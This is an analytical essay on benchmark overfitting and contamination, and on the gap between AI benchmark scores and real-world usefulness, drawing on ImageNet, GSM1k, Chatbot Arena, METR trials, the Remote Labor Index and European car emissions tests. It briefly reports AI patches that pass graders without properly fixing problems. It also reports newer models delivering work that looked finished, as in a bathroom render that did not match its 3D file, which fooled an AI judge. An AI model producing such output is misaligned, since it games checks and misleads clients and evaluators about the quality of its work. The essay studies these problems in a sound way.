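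Such a fresh matched test consists of new, unpublished items built to the same recipe and difficulty as the public benchmark. The difficulty is the hardest thing to match. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, rebuilt two image-recognition benchmarks and divided the drop in a model's score into three parts:

drop = overfitting to the old items + extra difficulty of the new items + chance

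Chance matters little in a large test. With 10,000 items, it usually moves a score by less than a point. But a single model's scores aren't enough to separate the other two parts, overfitting and harder items. A fall from 80% to 70% could come from either. Comparing many models helps. Harder items lower every score, while overfitting should cause the largest drops in the newest models, because their developers had the longest time to tune against the old items.

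### The rebuilt ImageNet test

In ImageNet, a test researchers competed on for most of the 2010s, a model sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Recht and colleagues collected new photographs from Flickr, the source of the originals, with roughly the same upload dates. At least ten paid online workers saw each photograph and marked it if it showed the right category. The team used the share who marked it as a measure of how easy it was. They then chose 10,000 photographs whose shares matched those in the old test.

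| Model | Old test | New test | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |

Models typically lost 11 to 14 points on the new ImageNet test, or about five years of progress in the field. Their ranking barely changed, though, and the better models lost slightly less. Between AlexNet and PNASNet, accuracy rose by 26.4 points on the old test and 28.2 on the new one. If overfitting had caused the drop, the gain should have been smaller on the new test, just as most of the official improvement in European cars did not occur on the road. CIFAR-10, the other benchmark that the researchers rebuilt, gave a similar result. They concluded that overfitting was unlikely to explain the lower scores.

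Measured in errors rather than correct answers, progress from AlexNet to PNASNet was smaller on the new test, with errors falling by 50% compared with 61% on the old one. Overfitting could explain this difference, but a harder test would have the same effect. The stable ranking is stronger evidence that no developers overfitted much more than others, because models would otherwise have changed places. Recht and colleagues concede that they could not detect overfitting that affected every model about equally.

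They also showed how much the choice of photographs matters. On the photographs that workers had marked most often, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the old test, whereas on the matched set it was 11.8 points lower. Both sets came from the same pool and had correct labels. The 14-point difference was about as large as the range in accuracy among all the neural networks they tested that outperformed AlexNet.

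*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) explains why the matching failed. Suppose half of all workers would mark a typical Flickr photograph, and 80% would mark a typical ImageNet one. If a researcher shows each Flickr photograph to ten workers and keeps those that eight of them mark, many will be photographs that fewer than 80% of all workers would mark, and that reached eight by chance. ImageNet photographs with the same eight marks are more likely to have a true rate near 80%. The two sets then appear equally easy, but the new one is harder.

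In the paper's simplified model, only part of the new set has the difficulty of the original, and the rest resembles the unfiltered pool:

properly matched share = n / (n + α + β)

Here n is the number of workers per photograph, and α and β describe how difficulty varies across the pool. With the illustrative values α = β = 2, the properly matched share is 71% with ten workers and 91% with forty.

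Engstrom and colleagues then showed each photograph to forty new workers. On average, 85.2% of workers marked an original photograph and 80.7% marked a new one, although the new ones had scored slightly higher in the earlier measurements. After correcting for this bias, the researchers could not explain 3.6 points (±1.5) of the 11.7-point drop. Harder photographs therefore caused about 70% of the drop, which had looked like a clear case of overfitting.

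### Kaggle's hidden test items

Splitting a test at random avoids the problem of matching difficulty. Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, randomly divides each test set into a public part and a private part. Competitors submit predictions for every item without knowing which part it belongs to. They see their score on the public part throughout the competition, but the winner is determined by scores on the private part.

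*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions, the most popular of which had about 35,000 submissions. In most of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the average difference was within two points, and the differences centred on zero. Five had larger differences, but their test sets were very small or not split properly at random. The researchers found more signs of overfitting among the top tenth of submissions, though the effect was typically less than one point.

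This is good evidence that repeated attempts at a test do little by themselves to inflate scores. But Kaggle's competitors never saw the correct answers for the public part, so they could not train on them. Developers of language models often can, because many benchmarks publish their answers. Roelofs and colleagues also suggest using at least 10,000 test items to protect against overfitting, and SWE-bench Verified has only 500.

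### A second set of arithmetic problems

GSM8k is a collection of school arithmetic problems OpenAI published in 2021. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) created a matched set of 1,205 problems called GSM1k and kept it unpublished. Each writer saw three GSM8k problems with a given number of steps and wrote a new one with the same number, without using a language model. A second person then solved the new problem without seeing the answer. This check and a final audit cut 2,108 problems to 1,375, and the researchers dropped another 170 to make the answers about as large as those in GSM8k.

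The researchers also used human tests to check whether the new problems were comparable to those in GSM8k. When 19 people tried to pick the one new problem out of five, they succeeded 22% of the time, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. Another 14 people solved an average of 4.4 new problems in 15 minutes, against 4.1 GSM8k problems, so the new set may be slightly easier. The researchers tested models released before GSM8k as well, but those results are weak evidence because GPT-2 solved less than 1% of either set.

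| Model | GSM8k | GSM1k | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8.0 |
| Math-Shepherd 7B | 82.6% | 75.4% | 7.2 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6% | 50.4% | 6.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 81.7% | 80.6% | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | 0.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% | −0.1 |

The largest drops are about four times their standard error, so chance can't explain them. A harder fresh test can't explain them either, because other models did equally well on both tests. Scores fell for nearly every version and size of Microsoft's Phi models and most of the Mistral models, but hardly fell for the strongest models of the time. Overfitting therefore varied between developers, and sometimes between models from the same developer.

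The drop for a single model is less certain than the overall pattern because it can change with the prompt. With a different prompt, Phi-2's drop shrank from 6.3 points to 3.4, while the drop for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro grew from 0.5 to 3.5. The same change raised one DeepSeek mathematics model's GSM8k score from 19% to 76% and turned its 3-point gain on the new problems into a 6-point drop. The test setup therefore has to suit the model, even when both sets of problems use the same one.

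A small drop also doesn't show that a model never saw the test. Suppose two models have each memorised a fifth of the items they could not otherwise solve. One can solve 50% of new items, so it scores 60% on the old test and drops by 10 points on a new one. The other can solve 93% of new items, so it scores 94.4% on the old test and drops by only 1.4 points. Zhang and colleagues think the strongest models had probably learned to solve such problems whether or not they had seen the test items. They point out that Mistral is unlikely to have kept the test out of the training data for its largest model alone.

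Contamination explains only part of the overfitting. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8k, a sign that they had seen it in training, tended to have larger drops in score, but the correlation was modest. Math-Shepherd's score fell by 7.2 points, though it showed little sign of having memorised the problems. The Llemma models' scores hardly fell, even though their published training data included a few GSM8k problems. Developers can also overfit by training on very similar problems, or by keeping whichever version of a model scores best on the benchmark.

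These results are from mid-2024, when GSM8k scores were already close to the maximum. OpenAI's audit later found that leading models could reproduce SWE-bench solutions, so contamination has continued in more capable models.

### Two very large drops

In *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025), Hasan, Babar and colleagues deliberately made small models cheat by training them on the test items of HELM-lite, a public collection of ten benchmarks. One model with 69 million parameters, tiny for a language model, scored 89.7% on the general-knowledge test MMLU after training on its items, compared with 80.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model on the public leaderboard. The small model scored less than 3% on the other nine benchmarks, which is worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice ones.

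The experiment shows that a nearly useless model can top a leaderboard, but not that developers build such models. Anyone who tried one would immediately notice that it was nearly useless. A developer who wanted to cheat without being caught would add test items to the training data of an already good model, whose score would fall much less on a fresh test.

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) reports a drop of similar size with no sign of overfitting. Sharma and Chopra gave five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 80 programming problems to solve in different languages. The best models solved all of them in Python and JavaScript. In five obscure languages, including one whose programs consist entirely of spaces, tabs and line breaks, the best result was 11%, even when models could see the errors and try again.

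The underlying problems were the same, but this was not a matched test, because the languages' inventors made them awkward on purpose and a human Python programmer would struggle with them too. Sharma and Chopra attribute the drop mainly to the models' unfamiliarity with the languages. Their results show that skill in Python may not transfer to an unfamiliar language, but they don't show that the Python scores were inflated.

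### Chatbot Arena and Llama 4

Chatbot Arena ranks models by popular vote. A user types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The ranking then uses a statistical model in which each AI model i has a strength π_i:

chance that model i beats model j = π_i / (π_i + π_j)

Some user questions repeat from month to month, so the ranking may be easier to overfit than it would be if every question were new. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that 7.3% of the questions in their December 2024 data appeared again word for word in January.

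Singh and colleagues' main finding is that Chatbot Arena let some developers test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. They counted 27 private versions from Meta leading up to its Llama 4 release, and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. They also entered two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. The paper discloses that more than half of its authors worked for Cohere, a developer with its own models in the ranking.

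Arena, which operates the ranking, replied in *Our Response* that the two scores were within the normal margin of error and that any developer could enter as many versions as capacity allowed. The first point is correct, but that margin of error is also why selective reporting works. Each score had a margin of about 20 points either way, or a standard error of about 10. On average, the best of 27 identical copies would score about two standard errors, or 20 points, above their true level. Further votes after publication would gradually remove this advantage, but not the advantage of choosing among versions that really differ. The paper's own simulations give conflicting figures for the total gain, about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 from twenty in another.

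Singh and colleagues also trained three versions of a model with different amounts of Arena data. On 500 Arena questions set aside for testing, the win rate against a Llama model rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% with a training mix that was 70% Arena data. The score on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, stayed about the same, going from 66.5% to 65.9%. They interpret this as overfitting, but the model improved on questions outside its training data, and there was little reason for chat data to improve its MMLU score. The model may have learned to give answers that Arena's voters like. Whether that is gaming depends on whether other users like those answers too.

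The Llama 4 episode is a clearer case of gaming. An "experimental" version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on LMArena, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that users soon noticed that the public version lacked the experimental version's expressive, emoji-filled answers. In a statement reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made clear that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

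A fresh set of questions would probably not have exposed this, because voters would have liked the experimental version's answers to those too. Users discovered the difference by comparing that version with the model Meta had released. This is like comparing a carmaker's specially prepared test car with one from a showroom.

### When rankings survive

Even if scores fall on a new test, a benchmark can still show which model is better. Moritz Hardt, a co-author of the Kaggle study, argues in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that rankings, not scores, were the main scientific product of benchmarks in the ImageNet era. Researchers built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that matches ImageNet in size but otherwise differs from it as much as possible. When they trained the main ImageNet model designs on it from scratch,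 the designs ranked in the same order.

Hardt thinks this stability is weaker for language models. The ImageNet models were all trained on the same data, but language models are trained on different and mostly undisclosed data, so a worse model may rank higher because it was trained more on similar tasks. For example, in the GSM1k study, Math-Shepherd was 0.9 points ahead of the much larger Llama 3 70B on the public problems but 5.2 points behind on the new ones. Phi-2 was also ahead of Llama 2 70B on the public problems and behind it on the new ones.

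A ranking that combines many tasks can also change without any model getting better or worse. Hardt compares such a ranking to an election in which the tasks are the voters and the models are the candidates, and shows that the order of the leaders can depend on which other models are included. For example, adding a few weak models to a popular benchmark can change which strong model comes first.

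Hardt proposes correcting for unequal practice by training every model on the same task-specific data just before the test. This compares the models' underlying ability more fairly. But customers use the model as the developer released it, so a score obtained this way may predict field performance less well than a score on new items.

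## Do AI benchmark gains show up in use?

All three views assume that there is a widening gap to explain. Fuel records show that the gap widened for European cars, but whether AI benchmark scores have risen faster than field performance is still disputed. Most studies measure the gap once, with models from a single date, so they can't show a trend. Few repeat the same field measurement with newer models. The studies also differ in how closely they resemble real use, from developers doing their own work to AI agents serving simulated customers.

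### Developers working with and without AI

From February to June 2025, METR ran a randomised trial of AI tools in conditions close to everyday use. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks in mature open-source projects, on which they had worked for five years on average. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers usually used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, according to *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still thought it had cut it by 20%.

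At the time, the best models could solve 40% to 52% of the SWE-bench Verified problems on their own. Models with those scores could evidently still slow down an expert. But the trial doesn't rule out that AI helped other people in early 2025, because someone new to a project may need much more help than someone who has known it for five years.

METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones submitted more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones. Both confidence intervals include no change, ranging from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

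METR considers the data unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time AI saves, because many developers no longer want to work without it. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One completed none of the tasks where AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made it easier to refuse. Some developers ran several AI agents at once or did other work while an agent was busy, so they could not say exactly how long a task had taken.

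*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis, estimates a speedup of 6% across the whole sample and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If the held-back tasks were mostly of that kind, the true average would be higher than 6%, though these figures alone don't suggest a dramatic difference.

The evidence for a change between the two trials is stronger than the evidence for the speedup itself. Returning developers went from taking 19% more time with AI to taking 18% less, a change of about 2.3 standard errors if the trials are treated as independent. Only ten of the 16 developers returned, and they had had more time to learn the tools. Still, the field result moved from a slowdown to a probable speedup while benchmark scores were rising.

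Surveys are easier to repeat than trials, but they rely on the kind of judgement that developers got wrong in 2025. In a METR (2026) survey, respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 times as valuable for March 2027. The median respondent also claimed to work three times as fast with AI.

In the first trial, developers thought they were 1.25 times as fast with AI but were actually 0.84 times as fast, so they overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Applying the same correction to the survey would reduce the threefold speedup to twofold, still far above the 1.2-fold speedup that the second trial measured for returning developers, although that trial did not include some of the keenest users. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group for the change in value, possibly because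 they had these earlier findings in mind.

If people overstate the benefit by a constant factor, the trend in their answers is still informative. The estimated value rose by about 50% in a year, and the returning developers' relative speed rose by about 45% between the trials. The intervals are wide, so the agreement is partly luck, and value is not the same as speed.

Company profits would be a stricter measure than employees' opinions. But profits also depend on prices, competitors and how many employees use the tools, so they could stay flat for years while the models became more useful.

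### Epic's sepsis warnings

Hospitals can compare a model's predictions with what happened to the patients. The best-known example is old and involves a much simpler kind of AI. Epic, which makes hospital records software, supplies a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The first version did well in internal validation, but when Wong and colleagues validated it externally in 2021, it missed 67% of sepsis cases, as Mondal and Bhardwaj recount.

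Results also varied widely between outside evaluations. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it. Random guessing would give 0.5. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 for the first version.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the new version trains on local data, whereas the first used the same fixed coefficients everywhere. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92 for 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems, but the model still produced many false alarms.

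A model with a high AUC can still raise many false alarms because most patients don't have sepsis. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have it, and the model flags 40 of them and 10% of the other 950. Staff then receive 135 alarms, of which 95 (70%) are false.

Epic's model is one of the few whose successive versions were measured in similar ways in the field, and the later version did better. Some of the improvement may reflect differences between the hospitals. Even these data show only how well the predictions matched the diagnoses, not whether the warnings saved lives.

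### Patches that maintainers would reject

METR's merge study is further from actual use because its reviews were hypothetical. But the maintainers judged patches from successive models without knowing who or what had written them, so the study shows both how well the models did and how that changed from one model to the next.

The gap grew by 9.6 points a year with METR's correction for the maintainers' strictness, and by 15.5 without it. These figures imply that the grader's pass rate rose by about 28 points a year. The maintainers' acceptance rate rose by about 12.5 points, or 18 with the correction. So 45% to 66% of the benchmark improvement also satisfied the maintainers. In the Dutch data on cars, only about 35% of the official improvement occurred on the road.

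The evidence that the gap in coding widened is strong without the correction (the trend is 3.4 times its standard error) but much weaker with it (1.7 times). The correction assumes that maintainers would reject acceptable AI patches as often as they rejected human ones.

The trend also varies by project. In Sphinx, a tool for writing documentation, the gap widened by 21 points a year, with a standard error of 7.6. In scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, it narrowed by 12 points a year, with a standard error of 10.

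Maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches help explain what changed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the grader much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed without properly fixing the problem. Between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the number of passing patches rose only from 60 to 63, but code quality improved most, and the grader doesn't check that, so the gap probably narrowed. GPT-5 had 61 passing patches, almost as many as Sonnet 4.5, but its code quality, which matters to maintainers, was substantially worse.

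### Freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index (RLI), from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, is still a test, but it uses real commissions. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes 240 projects, including product design, architecture, video and data analysis. Most are past work that freelancers on the platform Upwork sold to the researchers. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

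An AI agent receives the client's brief and files. Three human evaluators then compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects in which a majority of evaluators decide that the client would.

| Date | Best model | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
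| First half of 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The best agent went from six projects to about 99 in 13 months. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives the latest score, about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The July score comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, but the center's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* puts it at 16.1%. The two July figures would fit 38 of all 240 projects and 37 of the 230 that the researchers keep private.

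Better harnesses contributed to the rise. For the July results, each agent had up to 24 hours and a virtual desktop with more than 30 professional programs. A second agent criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project, except for Fable 5, which got $150 because it costs more to run. The Center for AI Safety gives no score for an older model in the new harness, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from the models themselves. This matters less to customers, since a better harness can be as useful as a better model.

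In October 2025, the agents often failed in obvious ways. About 36% of their deliverables were incomplete, and 18% had corrupted or unusable files. One video lasted eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes. Fable 5's work in July looked much better, but none of the three examples the Center for AI Safety published met a professional standard.

The RLI leaves out projects that require talking to the client or working in a team, and work that evaluators can't easily inspect, such as back-end software. An agent could therefore score 100% and still be worse than people at much remote work. Keeping 230 projects private makes contamination unlikely. But developers now announce RLI scores with new models, which gives them a reason to optimise for this test too.

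The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge, and in this test a gap did widen. The researchers tuned the judge so that its overall acceptance rate for four older models matched the human rate of 3.3%, then applied it to two newer models.

| Model | Human evaluators | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The tuning forced the judge to agree with humans on the older models, so some error on new ones was likely. But an error of two or three times the true rate is too large to ignore. The newer models were better at making work that looked finished. GPT-5.5, for example, supplied a crude 3D model of a bathroom and an attractive picture from an image generator. An evaluator had to open the 3D file to notice that the picture didn't match it. The gap widened even though the developers had presumably never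 trained their models against this judge.

### One employer's own tasks

Epoch AI tested models on its staff's regular work, including graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards it sets for people. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the criteria on average. In an earlier attempt by one Epoch researcher, AI failed every task. The two results suggest rapid improvement, but they don't give a measured trend because the newer test covers more tasks.

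Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that the newest models still fell short of what Epoch expects of an employee. None of the six models met that standard, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. A model can satisfy most of a task's criteria and still leave work that someone has to finish. Scores that count partial success will therefore make a model look better than an employer's decision to accept or reject its work would.

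### Where the "37% gap" comes from

According to a widely repeated claim, AI agents for businesses show a 37% gap between laboratory benchmarks and real-world performance. Firstsource's *The benchmark is the demo. Production is the test* traces the figure to a November 2025 paper that supposedly drew on production data from Amazon's cloud business, AWS. Prefactor's *From Lab to Liability* instead credits a 2026 analysis by Kili Technology.

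*Beyond Accuracy* (Mehta, November 2025) mentions a 37% gap between laboratory tests and production but didn't measure it. For the figure, it cites a 2024 AWS paper under the wrong authors' names. That paper, *Towards Effective GenAI Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Shu, Das and colleagues, 2024), reports no production results.

Shu and colleagues compared a team of AI agents with a single agent on 90 handwritten scenarios. One language model played the user, another simulated the tools, and a third judged whether the agents had succeeded.

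| Type of task | Team of agents | Single agent | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software development | 90% | 53% | 37 |
| Travel planning | 90% | 60% | 30 |
| Mortgage financing | 90% | 80% | 10 |

The widely quoted 37% is the difference in the first row. Each type of task had 30 scenarios, so the team succeeded in 27 and the single agent in 16. The figure compares two ways of organising agents in a simulation, so it is not evidence of a gap between benchmarks and field performance.

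Mehta's own experiment doesn't measure production results either. The paper's measure of "production success" was how ready for deployment the agents seemed to 15 experts. Accuracy alone had a reported correlation of 0.41 with this measure, compared with 0.83 for a broader score that included cost and reliability. The result shows that experts care about more than accuracy.

### Scores and use over the same months

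Three comparisons are possible between changes in benchmark scores and changes in something closer to use. The months match only roughly.

| Period | Benchmark | Closer to use |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 to September 2025 | SWE-bench Verified, METR's 95 problems: 32% → 66% | Maintainers' acceptance rose 45% to 66% as fast |
| Early 2025 to early 2026 | SWE-bench Verified, best score: 40–52% → 81% | Time per task with AI: 19% longer → 18% shorter |
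| Late 2025 to mid-2026 | SWE-Bench Pro, best score: 23% → 80% | RLI, best score: 2.5% → 15.8% |

The comparison with maintainers is the best evidence that scores rose faster than usefulness, and it is the only comparison in which the benchmark and the field measure judge the same patches. In METR's developer trials, the benchmark and the field result both improved, but they have no common unit, so their rates of improvement can't be compared.

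How much more SWE-Bench Pro scores improved than RLI scores depends on the scale. SWE-Bench Pro rose by 57 points and the RLI by 13, but the ratio of successes to failures grew about 13-fold on SWE-Bench Pro and sevenfold on the RLI, a much smaller difference. The two tests also cover different work, and about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken.

More recent results suggest that the gap has narrowed. The best RLI score rose by more than 25 points between July and November 2026. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro scores could not have risen that much because they were already around 80%, so part of the narrowing is due to saturation. Saturation doesn't affect the change from a slowdown to a probable speedup in METR's trials, because time saved has no ceiling near the current results.

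The evidence on coding is thinnest for the newest models, where it would be most useful. METR's merge study ends with Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it can't show whether maintainers' acceptance rate has caught up with the grader's pass rate since September 2025. The developer trial is also becoming harder to repeat, because the developers who benefit most from AI are the least willing to work without it.

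## How gaming can be separated from other causes

Even if AI benchmark scores have clearly risen faster than usefulness, gaming may not be the cause. Europe's switch to a new car test comes closest to an experiment on this question, because it gave many cars two official values at once.

### Two official values for the same car

For a few years after the WLTP arrived in 2017, many new cars had CO2 values from both the old test and the new one. About 4.6 million of the 15.2 million cars registered in the EU in 2018 had both values, according to *Impact of WLTP introduction on CO2 emissions from M1 and N1 vehicles* (Chatzipanagi, Pavlovic and colleagues, 2020). Using German drivers' fuel records, Dornoff and colleagues put the gap for 2018 cars at 33% under the old test and 8% under the new one. The gap under the new test grew to 14% by 2022, or to 11–12% in the ICCT's revised series.

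Both 2018 figures are based on the same road consumption, so a sudden change in drivers, roads or fuel prices can't explain the drop from 33% to 8%. The comparison doesn't rule out that driving became gradually more demanding before 2018, because that would have raised both gaps.

The comparison doesn't show why the old values were so low. The new test might be more representative, or it might leave fewer loopholes. Pavlovic, Ciuffo and colleagues (2018), in *How much difference in type-approval CO2 emissions from passenger cars in Europe*, simulated the effect of each change in the rules and expected official values to rise by about 25%. The new rules for measuring a car's resistance on the track contributed the most, about 10%. Changes to the laboratory procedure added 8%, and changes to how carmakers process their results and how they declare them added about 5% each.

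For one car, ICCT (2018) attributed an increase of only 3% to the new driving cycle, compared with 8% to 16% for resistance and weight. This seems to favour the loophole explanation, because the old cycle was the part of the test that most obviously failed to resemble real driving, but a small net effect can result from large effects that offset each other. TNO (2016) pointed out that the WLTP's higher speeds raise the result, while its smaller cold-start effect and smaller share of low-load driving at constant speed lower it. The rules on resistance and weight don't separate the two explanations either, since they make the test more realistic and also close loopholes.

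### When carmakers wanted a worse result

The growth in the gap from 8% to 14% looks like carmakers learning to game the new test, the WLTP. TNO had warned that keeping the improvement the test brought would require continued attention.

The gap may also have grown because carmakers stopped gaming the test in the opposite direction. During the changeover, they had a reason to want high WLTP values, because the EU would convert each carmaker's old limit into a new one for 2021 to 2024 using the ratio of its WLTP values to its NEDC values in 2020 (Dornoff, Tietge and Mock, 2020). A carmaker with an old limit of 95 g/km and a true ratio of 1.20 would get a new limit of 114 g/km, or 119 g/km if it overstated its WLTP values by 4.5%.

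In July 2018 the European Commission accused carmakers of inflating their emissions figures to skew carbon targets. *EU carmakers 'inflating' emissions to skew carbon targets* (Müller, 2018) reports that declared WLTP emissions were on average 4.5% above the measured ones, and up to 13% above for some models. The Commission also saw some evidence that carmakers had set up cars differently for the two tests. *Ending the cheating and collusion* (Transport & Environment, 2018) lists the methods the Commission described: starting the WLTP test with a flat battery, leaving the stop-start system off and running the engine at higher speeds.

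The German carmakers' association replied that reporting higher emissions would be counterproductive. The objection is reasonable because a high official value can put off buyers and raise a car's tax. The rules also required the declared value to be at least as high as the measured one, so some excess could be an ordinary safety margin. Chatzipanagi and colleagues later examined 166 groups of similar vehicles. For the most energy-demanding version in each group, the excess was below 5% in 70% of cases, between 5% and 10% in 26%, and above 10% in 4%.

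If official values were 4.5% too high in 2018 and accurate by 2022, the gap would have grown from 7.7% to 12.5% (1.077 × 1.045 = 1.125) with no change in the cars or their drivers. That increase is about three quarters of the growth that Dornoff and colleagues reported, and more than the total growth in the revised series. It is an upper limit, because carmakers probably kept some safety margin.

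So the same increase fits two opposite accounts of what carmakers were doing. Comparing measured with declared values would help show which account is right, but the public EU data did not distinguish between these values, and Dornoff, Tietge and Mock asked authorities to publish both. Independently repeating the WLTP on cars from each year would help more, because it would also reveal whether the test cars had been specially prepared.

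The later trend gives the gaming view only modest support. In 2018 Transport & Environment cited a forecast that the WLTP gap would grow from 23% in 2020 to 31% in 2025, and that test flexibilities would account for 15 points of the 2025 gap. On-board meters showed a gap of only 19% for combustion cars in 2023. The new rules may have closed most of the loopholes, or carmakers may have needed them less because they could meet their limits by selling electric cars. The forecast also included plug-in hybrids, whose gap has grown greatly for a different reason.

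### Other causes of a widening gap in AI

The gap has more innocent explanations in AI, because the product, its users and their tasks can all change within months. The table gives the usual direction of each effect and a way to control for it.

| Cause | Effect on the gap | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Users give better models harder tasks | Widens it | Give old and new models the same field tasks |
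| New kinds of users arrive | Widens it if they are less skilled, narrows it if their tasks are easier | Follow the same users, or report each group separately |
| Harness or compute budget differs | Widens it if the test setup is better than the users' setup, narrows it if worse | Fix both, and record cost and effort |
| Developer updates the model silently | Either | Record the version, and retest the one in use |
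| Benchmark becomes saturated | Narrows it | Add harder items, and ignore trends near the ceiling |
| Test items are broken | Strict graders narrow it, lenient ones widen it | Audit the items, and score the sound ones separately |
| Benchmark covers few occupations | Widens it if progress is fastest in those occupations | Compare the test with field results in the same occupations |

The change in tasks is probably the most misleading of these, because it can make a better model look worse. In an invented example, an old model succeeds at 80% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones, and a new model at 85% and 50%. The old model's users give it 75% easy tasks, so it succeeds 70% of the time overall. Users trust the new model with harder work, so only 40% of its tasks are easy and its overall rate is 64%. The raw success rate falls by 6 points, even though the new model would have succeeded 76%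 of the time on the old mix of tasks, a gain of 6 points.

Sorting tasks by difficulty would help, but someone has to judge difficulty, and users' judgements may shift as models improve. Randomly sending some of the same requests to the old model is better, and it also controls for new users because both models serve the same people during the same weeks.

The range of occupations can have a similarly large effect. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that programming makes up a fifth of a model's use. If the success rate rises by 20 points in programming and 5 points in everything else, the average rises by 8. A programming benchmark that correctly measures the 20-point gain will then show 12 points more improvement than the field average.

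Differences in harness can distort comparisons even within programming. A coding agent combines a model with a harness, which includes its tools, its working environment and the information it receives. *Coding Benchmarks Are Misaligned with Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) argues that changing any of these components can shift a score by about as much as moving to the next generation of model. A score difference between a developer's best harness from this year and an ordinary one from last year may therefore reflect the harnesses more than the models.

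Epoch AI's page on DeepSWE, a newer coding benchmark, is a good example of the control. Every model uses the same harness at a stated level of reasoning effort and attempts the full set of tasks four times. Epoch AI also records the average cost, the amount of text generated and the number of steps. Timeouts count as failures, but faults in the provider's infrastructure do not. These rules make the models comparable with each other, but comparing them with field performance would also require knowing which harness and effort level customers use.

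A developer may update a model without announcing it, so the model that earned the score may no longer be the one customers use. A cheaper replacement might widen the gap, while a better one might narrow it. Retesting the current version under the original conditions can reveal such a change, but a much lower score could also mean that the developer originally tested a special version, as in the Llama 4 episode. Only a retest on launch day can distinguish these two explanations.

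Broken items can lower a benchmark's real ceiling, which affects when it saturates. The Centre for Software Excellence's *Before You Score the Model, Score the Benchmark* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 scored 87.6% on SWE-bench Verified, or 438 of 500 problems. An earlier OpenAI audit found 82 seriously flawed problems, which leaves at most 418 sound ones. The model must therefore have passed at least 20 flawed problems, so the last few points of its score are hard to interpret as ability.

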